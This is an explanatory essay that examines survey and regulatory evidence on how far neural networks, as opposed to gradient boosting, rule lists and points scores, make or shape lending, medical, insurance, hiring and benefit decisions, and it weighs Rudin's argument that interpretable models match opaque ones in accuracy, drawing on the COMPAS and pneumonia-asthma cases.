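Suppose Dana's bank uses a neural network to read the income on her payslip, then enters that figure into a points score for lending. If the network reads €30,000 as €20,000, she loses 20 points, even though every weight in the score is public. A survey might record the bank's lending system as a neural network, a points score or both. The best description for Dana would show which part made the mistake.

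### Workplaces

Estimates of what organisations run internally are scarcer and much older. In 2018 Hilary Mason, then in charge of machine learning at the data software company Cloudera, told BigDATAwire that deep learning made up 5 to 10 per cent of the production jobs on its customers' clusters, meaning jobs that do an organisation's regular work rather than experiments. She said the share would have to reach about 40 per cent before Cloudera built much special support for deep learning into its product.

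Her estimate covers only Cloudera's customers, and the company did not explain in the article how it was made. But it agrees with what SAS, a competitor, was seeing at the time. Mary Beth Moore, a text analytics expert at SAS, said that demand for deep learning was still mostly for work with images. Older methods prevailed even in most kinds of text analysis, apart from translation and chatbots.

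Less than three years later, a survey produced a figure many times higher. *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2021* (Loukides, 2021) covered 3,574 readers of newsletters from O'Reilly, a technology publisher. About a quarter of them had AI products in use that were earning money. Of these, 67 per cent used deep learning and 82 per cent used supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. The two groups overlap because respondents could choose several methods and deep learning is often supervised.

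Mason estimated a share of jobs, while Loukides reported a share of people, so their figures don't show that deep learning's share rose from under 10 per cent to 67 per cent. Both could have been right in the same year. For example, if 100 companies each run 15 models, and 67 of the companies use one neural network each while the rest use none, then 67 per cent of companies use deep learning, but only 67 of the 1,500 models, or 4.5 per cent, are neural networks.

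The survey's other answers suggest that older methods still had many uses. Of the respondents with working products, 83 per cent used structured data, such as log files and measurements taken over time, while 52 per cent used images and video and 23 per cent used audio. Loukides thought the figure for images looked low given the amount of research on computer vision, but saw no reason why business should match academic research. The respondents were readers of a publisher's AI newsletter, who are likely to be more interested in new methods than the average company, and only 0.2 per cent of them said they were in China.

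In the following year's survey, *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2022* (Loukides, 2022), 63 per cent of respondents whose organisations had AI in production used TensorFlow and 50 per cent used PyTorch. Both are tools for building neural networks. Sixty-three per cent used scikit-learn, which is mainly for older methods, so at least 26 per cent must have used both TensorFlow and scikit-learn.

These surveys all predate ChatGPT, so they cannot show what companies run now. They still show why percentages of users can mislead, because a company that tries out one network counts the same as a company that has replaced all its other systems with networks.

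### People and firms that use AI

General surveys of adoption are even less help, because they ask only whether a firm uses AI at all. They count a bank that uses a points score fitted by computer to past loans the same as a bank that uses an LLM, as long as both call it AI. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Between the two O'Reilly surveys, the share of respondents who said they were not using AI rose from 13 to 31 per cent, while the share with AI in production stayed at 26 per cent. The second survey had merged two of the possible answers, "considering" and "evaluating", and Loukides could not tell how much of the change this explained.

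He also pointed out that firms may use AI without knowing it. A company that buys an automated customer service product based on GPT-3 has deployed a neural network, even if it employs no one who could build one. Firms that advertise through Google or Facebook rely on those companies' AI. Surveys of AI specialists are likely to miss much of this use, which may have grown as more companies buy access to a foundation model instead of training their own.

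The number of chatbot users gives a reasonable idea of how many people have direct contact with neural networks. It doesn't give a share of AI, because there is no comparable count of the people affected by older systems, such as the points scores and sets of decision trees used to sort applications. Unlike chatbot users, these people rarely know that such a system was used.

Usage figures are also a poor measure of how much each use affects someone's life. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe five times a week adds more to the figures than someone who is refused a mortgage by a neural network once in ten years.

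### Replacement and addition

Neural networks' share of AI systems can rise because they replace older models or because people find new uses for them. If Dana's bank, which began with 20 networks among its 100 systems, replaces 16 of the other 80 with networks, it will have 36 networks out of 100. If it instead keeps all 80 and adds 25 networks to draft letters, summarise meetings and answer customers' questions, it will have 45 out of 125, which is also 36 per cent.

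In the first case, the bank may have given up 16 models that its staff could read. In the second, the bank still makes all its old decisions the same way, so none of them has become harder to explain. The new networks may cause other problems, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong interest rate.

Neural networks replaced older methods of computer translation, but the rise in generative AI patents looks more like an addition to other AI work. WIPO counted about 14,000 generative AI patent families in 2023, or 6.1 per cent of all AI families. That implies a total of roughly 230,000, of which about 216,000 were not generative. By 2025, the non-generative number had risen to about 397,000. Generative AI's share grew because its patents increased at a faster rate, even though other kinds of AI added far more patents. Many of those other patents may also involve neural networks, so the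 figures don't show whether older methods declined.

*From inference to prediction* reports that regression's share of scientific papers has fallen. The number of regression papers could have gone up every year while deep learning papers increased faster, so the falling share doesn't show that anyone has stopped using regression.

Klinger and colleagues describe how neural networks could replace other methods even where they aren't the best tool. Deep learning benefited from graphics processors, which were developed for video games but happened to suit it. Its success then attracted investment in more data and better hardware, which made it more attractive still. They call this a "hardware lottery", a term from a paper by Hooker. If they are right, a company might choose a network because the tools and trained staff are easy to find, even when a simpler model would do the job.

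A neural network added alongside an older system can also end up replacing it without anyone planning it. If the bank buys an LLM to summarise documents, a loan officer may start pasting in applications and asking it what to do. The bank's inventory would still list a points score for lending and a writing assistant for staff, so a count based on that inventory would show no change in the neural share of loan decisions.

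No known census counts deployed AI systems by model type. The available counts support the claim that the share of neural networks has grown since about 2012 in much of AI research, in patents, and in products that handle images, speech and text. They don't establish what fraction of all AI systems in use today are neural networks, or whether that fraction is rising among systems used for any particular kind of decision.

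To test the argument about accountability, a complete list of systems would also have to record what each system decides, how often, and how much weight the people in charge give to its output. The share that matters most to Dana is the 10 per cent in the third row of her bank's table. For real banks, hospitals, insurers and government offices, evidence on the corresponding share has to come from each sector separately.

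## Which kinds of model decide about loans, patients, claims and benefits

The third premise in the argument that the spread of neural networks creates risk is that they increasingly make or shape high-stakes decisions. The evidence available to test this premise varies by sector. Banks in Britain and the euro area have told their supervisors which methods they use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI medical devices it has authorised, but does not include the type of model. For insurance claims, job applications and welfare benefits, no known count of systems by model type covers a whole sector.

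### Finance in Britain

The broadest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a report on its joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers. The 118 firms that replied included 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three quarters of the firms already used AI. The survey counted each purpose for which a firm runs an AI system as one use case.

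Gradient boosting, the method with 500 small trees in Dana's example, made up 32 per cent of use cases. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, came second with 10 per cent. Random forests and decision trees, which are not neural networks, came next. Firms also reported linear models, older kinds of neural network, clustering methods and proprietary models from outside suppliers, but the report gives no percentages for these.

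Neural networks probably accounted for at least 17 per cent of AI use cases in British finance, plus an unknown amount for the older kinds of network. Firms said that foundation models, which are neural networks and mostly transformers, made up 17 per cent of their use cases. Their answers to a separate question suggest a neural share of only a tenth, perhaps because some firms that rent an LLM from a supplier listed it as a proprietary model. Gradient boosting was the most common single type of model, but the published figures do not rule out that all the neural types together were just as common.

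The figures also combine AI uses for every purpose. Operations and IT accounted for about 22 per cent of use cases, retail banking for 11 per cent and general insurance for 10 per cent. The Bank of England breaks down only foundation models by business area, so readers cannot tell how much of the 32 per cent for gradient boosting was used to approve loans and how much to find faults in computer systems.

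Firms also rated the "materiality" of each use case as low, medium or high. They rated 16 per cent of all use cases high, but only 12 per cent of those that ran on foundation models. Out of 1,000 use cases, 170 would run on foundation models. Firms would rate about 20 of these high, compared with about 140 of the other 830. About four of the 20 would be in retail banking, which includes lending to people like Dana.

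Materiality is a firm's own rating of a model's impact. A firm could base the rating on the money involved, the number of customers, the model's importance to business decisions, and the possible effect on its own solvency and profits. These factors don't include how badly a wrong decision could hurt a customer. If Dana's bank refuses her loan, it loses some interest, but she might be left without the car she needs to get to work. The bank could reasonably give a low rating to a trial of an LLM on 50 applicants like her. It could also give a high rating to a model that prices government bonds and never makes a decision about a household. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that firms keep foundation models out of high-stakes decisions.

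The two regulators also asked how well firms understood the AI technologies they used. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46 per cent reported only "partial understanding" and 34 per cent "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from third parties, which firms understood less well than their own, so the 46 per cent is not proof that neural networks baffle the firms that run them. In Burrell's terms, much of the problem may be secrecy. A lender that buys a gradient-boosted score without seeing the trees may understand it less well than another lender understands a small neural network it built and tested itself.

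The 34 per cent figure also needs caution, because each firm decided for itself what complete understanding meant, and a firm with one linear model counted the same as a firm with 50 use cases. Of the firms that used AI, 81 per cent applied some explainability method. The most popular methods estimate how much each input, such as income or existing debt, contributed to a model's predictions. Some firms may have counted having such a tool as part of understanding.

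The survey is now nearly two years old. Respondents expected the median number of use cases per firm to rise from 9 to 21 within three years, and another 36 per cent expected to start using AI for customer support, including chatbots. If they were right, the neural share has probably risen since, mostly because firms use AI for new tasks. We still would not know whether any firm had replaced the models that decide about loans. Comparisons with the 2022 survey don't show the trend, because they cover how many firms use AI (58 per cent in 2022, 75 per cent in 2024) and how much they buy from outside, but not the types of model.

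### Credit scoring and fraud detection in the euro area

The best evidence on lending comes from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises three- to four-hour meetings with 13 banks from nine countries between May and August 2025. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection.

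The workshops included only thirteen banks, but these covered most of the large banks that score borrowers with AI. According to the ECB, the ten that used AI for credit scoring made up about 67 per cent of the large banks that reported this use, which implies a total of about 15. The ten that used AI to detect fraud made up only about 26 per cent of the large banks that reported doing so, which implies a total of about 38.

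None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. They relied on what the ECB calls well-established machine learning techniques for credit scoring, and the ECB names gradient boosting as an example of what they used for fraud detection. Many ran the new models alongside their older scoring tools, at least for a time, because they thought the combination made decisions more accurate while keeping them explainable.

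The banks told the ECB that generative AI took too long to develop, cost too much and was not trustworthy enough for credit scoring, and that they preferred a system built for the particular kind of loan. These reasons at most partly support Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of many financial uses. Opacity may be part of the worry about trust, but a fully readable LLM would still have been expensive and built for other purposes. Simpler models also often predict about as well on data in rows and columns.

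The finding that no bank used generative AI doesn't rule out neural networks in credit scoring. Dana's network with 121 parameters outputs only a score, so a bank that used it could truthfully say that it had no generative AI in lending. "Well-established techniques" could also include such a network, since the method is decades old. Still, the workshops give no sign that the neural share in credit scoring was large.

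Banks could adopt transformers for fraud detection without using generative AI. A transformer works on sequences, and a customer's card payments form a sequence, like the words in a sentence. A bank could train a transformer on millions of payment histories and use it only to give each new payment a risk score. This would be a large neural network, possibly even a foundation model, but a survey about generative AI could miss it. In the British survey, 10 per cent of use cases ran on transformers, and these might include a few such models alongside those that summarise documents.

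An earlier survey covers more banks in less detail. *Special topic*, an analysis by the European Banking Authority (EBA), found that in spring 2024 most EU banks used regression, decision trees, language processing and neural networks. This means only that most banks had at least one neural network somewhere. The analysis puts the share of banks using general-purpose AI, a category that includes LLMs, at about a third in one passage and about 40 per cent in another. Banks used it mainly for customer support and internal processes, and the EBA observed that they did not yet consider it robust enough for other purposes, though some were experimenting with it for modelling risk.

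The banks gave all this information to their own supervisors, so they had some reason to sound cautious, and the ECB states that its summary is not a supervisory assessment. However, a generative credit model would be harder to hide from a supervisor than from a newspaper, and the banks' accounts are consistent with the high share of gradient boosting in Britain. For large lenders, the third premise had little support in 2025. There is less evidence about smaller lenders and online credit companies, which may use different kinds of model.

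### Medical devices

The premise that a growing share of AI systems are built on opaque neural networks fits medicine much better, at least for devices that interpret images. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list from September 1995 to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounted for 76.2 per cent of the list.

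In *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and Youn (2026) examined the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025 and divided them into periods.

| Period | Authorisations | In radiology | Radiology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 347 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 614 | 77.5% |

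The number of radiology devices rose by more than three quarters in the last period, but radiology's share fell because other specialties grew faster. Neurology, for instance, went from 6 authorisations to 45.

The list has six fields: the date of the decision, the submission number, the device's name, the company, the review panel and a code for the kind of product. None of them gives the type of model, so the share of devices that use neural networks has to be estimated from what the devices do and from research on similar tools.

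*Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 entries on the FDA's list by function. It classed 780 (57.5 per cent) as interpreting images and signals, and 380 (28 per cent) as supporting clinical decisions and making predictions. The rest planned treatments, took measurements or managed workflow. Neural networks have dominated image recognition since AlexNet, so most of the first group probably use them.

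Published research also suggests that neural networks are common in such devices. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging tools used at the patient's side and found that 18 used deep learning. One combined deep learning with gradient boosting, and one did not report its method. If 90 per cent of the 780 image and signal devices on the FDA list also used deep learning, about 700 devices would use it, or 52 per cent of the list, even if none of the others did. This is a rough guess, because the 20 studies are not a sample of FDA devices, only five of them reported approval by any regulator, and signals such as heart traces may differ from images. Still, neural networks would be rare on the list only if they were far less common in authorised devices than in research.

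Lee and Youn warn that devices on the list are not necessarily in use. A scanner in a thousand hospitals and a program that no hospital has bought each count once, but an updated version of a device can add a new entry. When Alshahrani grouped entries that seemed to be the same product, the 1,614 authorisations came to 1,195 devices.

The number of devices listed for a past year can also rise. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) used the list as it stood in May 2025 and found 168 devices authorised in 2024. In October 2026, Alshahrani found 235 for the same year. The FDA had probably added the others since, as it finds devices mainly by searching their documents for AI terms. The FDA says the list is not exhaustive, so counts for recent years may be too low.

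Many entries are only indirectly involved in decisions about patients. About a quarter (399) are imaging machines, such as ultrasound, CT and magnetic resonance scanners, with built-in AI functions. A neural network in a scanner may only remove noise from the image that a doctor then uses to make a diagnosis. Alshahrani points out that AI inside a machine may be less visible to its users than separate software. If the network smoothed away a small shadow on a lung, the doctor would have no reason to suspect anything was missing. Under the third premise, such a network influences a high-stakes decision but does not make it.

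According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI, including large language models, by June 2026. In March 2026 it gave a patient-facing application from the company RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which does not permit the company to sell it. Doctors may still be pasting notes into ordinary chatbots, but the FDA's list of authorised devices would not show this use.

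### What manufacturers disclose about their models

A hospital buying a device can look for the kind of model it uses in the summary that the FDA publishes for most devices. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues reviewed these summaries for 1,016 devices in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*. Of these, 55.8 per cent mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks, a type of network common in image work. Another 28.6 per cent used only basic AI terms, and 15.6 per cent gave no detail about AI.

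Loganathan and colleagues count 55.8 per cent of the summaries as having specific information about the algorithm. This is generous, because the term "machine learning" covers both a readable points score and a network with millions of parameters. The study gives no separate figure for deep learning, so the share of summaries that identify a neural network is somewhere below 55.8 per cent.

Disclosure was also patchy when the list was much shorter. Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020), in *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, identified 64 AI devices and found that the FDA's announcements used AI-related terms for only 29 of them. Some of the vocabulary is also ambiguous. In a study of 70 orthopaedic devices, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* did not count words such as "automate", "segment" and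 "algorithm" as clearly stating that a device used AI, because ordinary software can do those things too.

Explanations of individual results are rarer still. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of six qualities, including robustness, fairness and explainability, in summaries from 2021 to 2025. They screened 1,105 summaries and kept 519. Of these, 18 described a method for explaining the device's output, which is 3.5 per cent of the 519 and 1.6 per cent of all those screened. The usual method was to highlight the part of an image that had influenced the result.

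By comparison, 299 of the 519 summaries gave evidence of robustness, such as repeat measurements or tests on different equipment. The yearly proportion with evidence on explainability never rose above 5.5 per cent and was zero in 2023. Salih and colleagues assessed the summaries, not the devices, so some devices may have built-in explanations that their summaries leave out, and a hospital with only the summary would not know about them.

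Loganathan and colleagues note that many companies withhold details of their algorithms as intellectual property. Medical imaging is therefore probably the high-stakes sector where neural networks are most common, but buyers often cannot find out whether a given product contains one. Manufacturers could fix this at little cost by disclosing the type of model.

A hospital can test a device without knowing the model type if it has the device's outputs and the patients' later diagnoses, as researchers did with the sepsis model. But the public summaries often give the hospital little to compare its results with. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices authorised in 2024. The summaries for 49 of them gave both the share of sick patients the device caught and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared.

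### Insurance claims, job applications and benefits

Insurers use AI at least as widely as banks do. In the British survey, 18 of the 19 insurers (95 per cent) said they used it, the highest share of any group. Use cases with a high materiality rating were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. The Bank of England does not say what kinds of model these use cases involved.

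The work involved in these decisions suggests a mixture of model types. In an invented example, Dana's car is hit in a car park and she sends her insurer photographs of the damage. A neural network estimates the repair cost from the photographs, a gradient-boosted model compares the amount, the date and her past claims with earlier frauds, and an employee approves the payment. An underpayment may result from the neural network's estimate, while a month's delay on suspicion of fraud may result from the gradient-boosted model's output.

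Hiring depends more on text, which suits LLMs. In the British survey, foundation models made up 28 per cent of use cases in financial firms' human resources departments, against 17 per cent overall. Only legal departments had a higher share, at 29 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about hiring, because the Bank of England does not separate programs that rank applicants from other human resources uses, such as chatbots that tell employees how much leave they have left.

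Human resources also had the highest share of use cases from outside suppliers, at 65 per cent. An employer that buys a screening product may not know whether it contains an LLM, a set of decision trees or a list of keywords, and the applicant knows even less. Any survey of official systems would also miss some screening by LLM, because a recruiter can paste CVs into a general writing assistant, just as a loan officer can paste in loan applications.

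All these hiring figures come from banks, insurers and other financial firms, which have strict regulators and large compliance departments. They are a poor guide to other industries, and it is unclear whether shops, hospitals or software companies use LLMs more than financial firms do to choose staff.

For public benefits, the law usually sets out who is entitled to a payment and how much they should get, so a program that calculates the amount can consist entirely of written rules. Suppose Dana applies for housing benefit. A rule-based program checks her income and rent against the legal limits and finds that she qualifies. A second program, trained on old cases, flags her claim for inspection, and the office holds back her money for two months while an official looks into it. The second program had a greater effect on whether she could pay her rent than the one that calculated what she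 was owed. It is also the only one of the two that could sensibly be a neural network, though a simpler kind of model could be used instead.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and British public bodies publish algorithmic transparency records. These registers describe individual tools but do not count decisions by type of model. Testing the third premise with them would require classifying the model behind each entry and then finding out how many people it affects.

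### Who makes the final decision

The available figures use such different units that no one can rank the sectors by neural share, but they can stand side by side.

| Sector | Unit counted | Neural share | Date | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK finance, all purposes | AI use cases | Probably at least 17% | 2024 | Usually staff; 2% of use cases decide fully autonomously |
| Credit scoring, large euro-area banks | 10 banks | Not stated; none used generative AI | 2025 | Staff, except on some small retail loans |
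| Fraud detection, large euro-area banks | 10 banks | Not stated; none used generative AI | 2025 | Staff follow up the model's alerts |
| Medical devices, US | 1,614 authorisations | Not recorded; perhaps more than half | To June 2026 | Usually a clinician |
| Insurance, UK | 19 insurers | Not stated | 2024 | Not stated |
| Hiring, UK financial firms | AI use cases in human resources | Probably at least 28%, including other staff matters | 2024 | Not stated |
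| Government benefits | Individual tools in public registers | No known count | – | Depends on the tool |

The last column understates how powerful some of the systems are. In the British survey, 55 per cent of use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Others could make a range of decisions alone and passed critical or ambiguous ones to a person. These are percentages of use cases, so a few fully autonomous ones, such as card checks, could still account for a large share of all decisions.

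The banks told the ECB that AI supports human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans. The ECB's summary describes these decisions as "sometimes" automated in one place and "often" automated in another. Dana's loan of ten thousand euros is small for a large bank, so the exception could easily cover it, although the decision matters more to her than a refusal of a million euros might to a prosperous company.

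Banks also differ in what they mean by having a "human in the loop". The ECB found that in some cases the human's part was limited to explaining the credit decision to the customer on request. That employee has no influence on the decision and may know only what the model's explanation tool displays. In fraud detection, models raise alerts in real time, but at some banks a person gets involved only when, for example, a customer complains. If the system blocks a customer's card while she is paying for petrol, an investigator may clear her the next morning, too late for that payment.

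In hospitals, a clinician usually signs the diagnosis, but software can influence which patient the clinician sees first. A network that sorts 80 scans by urgency might wrongly put a patient with a bleed in the brain 75th. If a radiologist reaches the scan four hours later and reads it correctly, the hospital will record that a doctor made the diagnosis without error, even though the network's mistake delayed it.

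The third premise refers to decisions that neural networks "make or shape" because of such cases. Measuring how much a model shapes decisions requires knowing how often people overrule it, and whether they do so when it is wrong. Neither the British nor the euro-area figures on automation include this. A loan officer who rejects one in five of the model's recommendations is plainly exercising judgement, but if an officer has followed 4,000 in a row, the model may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading the applications.

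## Whether accuracy requires opacity

If Dana's bank refuses her loan using a model that nobody can follow, it can defend the model as more accurate. The bank might argue that a points score would be easier to explain but would turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. That defence fails if a readable model predicts just as well, because the bank could use that model without losing accuracy.

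Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that this is usually the case. She uses "black box" both for models too complicated for anyone to follow and for models that their owners keep secret.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin finds that deep networks and boosted trees seldom predict much better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data are well prepared and come in columns with a clear meaning, such as income or number of past arrests. She calls the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticizes a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows the trade-off without any data or units. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) print a similar diagram in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute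 in Toronto, although they also write that the two goals do not necessarily conflict.

Some organisations keep an opaque model and add a second, simpler model to explain it. She next argues that the second model can't match the first everywhere, because if it did, the organisation wouldn't need the first. If the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and Dana can't tell whether she is one of them. Even when the models agree, they may have used different facts.

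Rudin adds that opaque models are harder to use well. She says that COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but many may not know this. She also worries about typing errors, because COMPAS uses more than 130 facts. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

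She concludes that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. This conclusion depends mostly on her claim about accuracy. If readable models were much worse at finding cancer, for example, a hospital might reasonably use an opaque model despite its poor explanations.

In one of two examples from her own work, she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple.

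The other example, which is close to Dana's case, is a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and that one of them won a prize. She had a stake in the result because she was on the team that built the prize-winning model, but the contest is one of the few direct comparisons on credit data.

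### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin also offers a mathematical reason to expect good simple models, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) work out in detail in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways, and applied it to data that many different models fit about equally well.

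The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin of the best:

{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

Here f is any model under consideration, L(f) is its loss (a measure of its errors on the training data), f* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. Suppose the best model Dana's bank can find misjudges 20 per cent of its past loans, and the bank will accept one percentage point more. Then θ is 0.01, and the set contains every model that misjudges at most 21 per cent of them.

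A larger set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. Semenova and colleagues first illustrate this with 100,000 possible models, of which 1 per cent are good and a random sample are simple. If 526 models are simple, the chance that none of them is good is about half of one per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of all the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones to make that chance as small.

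They acknowledge that this is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. A points score differs from a neural network in systematic ways, and the simple models could all lie far from the good ones.

Their more realistic theorem therefore assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same predictions. It also assumes that a small change in predictions causes only a small change in loss. The simple neighbour of a good model must then be nearly as good itself. A large Rashomon set has room for many good models that are far apart, each with its own simple neighbour, so it contains many good simple models.

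The argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbours. That assumption is plausible for Dana's four facts, because a modest number of yes-or-no questions can approximate almost any sensible rule for combining them. It is much less plausible for a photograph, because nobody knows of a short list of rules that approximates what a good network computes.

Semenova and colleagues then tested the idea on 38 public tabular data sets, most with 15 to 25 columns. They ran five standard methods on each, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, and estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling 250,000 decision trees at a time, with θ set to five percentage points. Where the Rashomon set was large, all five methods scored within about five points of one another and did nearly as well on new data as on the training data.

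Even in those data sets, the "large" share of good trees was only about one in 10³⁹ or 10⁴⁰, far smaller than the lottery's one in a hundred, so finding a good simple model takes a clever search. Five points is also a generous margin for a bank like Dana's, which decides 20,000 loan applications a month, because it could mean 1,000 more mistakes a month.

The experiment did produce a test of whether a search for a simple model is likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different methods on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is more likely to succeed. The bank could run this test in an afternoon, before deciding whether to pay for the search.

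### Predicting who will reoffend

Researchers have compared the COMPAS software with simple models using records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from Broward County, Florida. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a defendant objected to a sentence that drew on a secret COMPAS score.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. In the Broward test the penalty was 0.005, so a rule had to correct the predictions for at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people, to be included. CORELS skips groups of lists that it can prove are no better than the best one found so far, so it can guarantee that no list does better on this measure than the one it returns.

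The data covered 6,907 people, 46 per cent of whom faced a new charge within two years. CORELS learned from nine tenths of the records and made predictions for the rest, ten times over with a different tenth each time. A typical list predicted a new charge for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The list predicted no new charge for everyone else. Such lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS when a medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied by almost two points from one tenth of the data to another, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either method is more accurate.

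Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got a similar result with even less. They used a linear model with two facts, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives its accuracy as 67 per cent, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Adding more facts didn't help, since a version with seven was right 66.6 per cent of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

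*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that 400 people online each judged 50 short descriptions of defendants and were right 62 per cent of the time on average. Pooling their answers raised this to 67 per cent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*.

Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objected. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that the risk score uses only six inputs, and that most of the 137 that Dressel and Farid mention describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the prediction. The company also suspected that they had tested the two-fact model on the same data they used to build it, which would overstate its accuracy. Dressel and Farid replied, in an email quoted by the AI Incident Database, that a two-fact model is as accurate as COMPAS however many inputs COMPAS uses.

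That answer is right about accuracy, and the CORELS test, which did use separate records, supports it. But both studies used a single county, so Equivant's request for a test elsewhere was fair. If the company is right about the six inputs, Rudin's point about typing errors is also weaker. With six entries and the same 1 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one mistake falls from 73 per cent to about 6 per cent.

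COMPAS is a poor example of the opacity of neural networks. Rudin writes that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it. The Broward studies therefore compare simple public models with a secret model that may be fairly simple too. They show that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy, but not whether a complicated model would have been more accurate.

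*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of research on predicting reoffending, found that logistic regression did about as well as more complex methods such as random forests. One likely reason is that the available data contain little more that would improve the predictions. A prediction that nobody in Broward County would reoffend would be right 54 per cent of the time, and the best models there are right only about 67 per cent of the time. Whether a person faces a new charge also depends on later events that the data don't record, such as losing a job or meeting a police patrol.

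### The asthma patients

A readable model is sometimes valuable because people can see that it has learned something dangerous from the data. In the 1990s, a project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that extracted rules from the same kind of data learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

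The pattern was real because hospitals treated pneumonia in people with asthma as an emergency and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so good that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody knew about.

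Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, which fits a separate curve for each fact about the patient and a few more for pairs of facts, then sums the results. A doctor can look at every curve. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model's AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest and 0.84 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared again, and because it had its own term, doctors could see and change it.

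Correcting the asthma term might make the model slightly less accurate on the hospital's old records, because asthma patients in those records survived more often. If so, a hospital that chose its model purely by test score would choose the uncorrected one. Accuracy on past data therefore can't show which model is safer.

Someone who suspects a problem with how a model handles asthma can test even an opaque model by changing only whether a patient has asthma and running it again. The advantage of Caruana's model was that it showed a pattern nobody had thought to test for.

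### Neural networks and tables

Most of the evidence so far compares readable models with secret scores and collections of trees, because neural networks used to do poorly on data in tables. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn et al., 2022) compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 data sets, most with around 10,000 rows, and the trees performed better even after extensive tuning of the networks. Useless columns hurt the networks' performance more, and the networks also had trouble with abrupt changes. If borrowers earning just below €18,000 a year default far more often than those earning just above it, a tree can capture this with one question, while a network tends to smooth it over.

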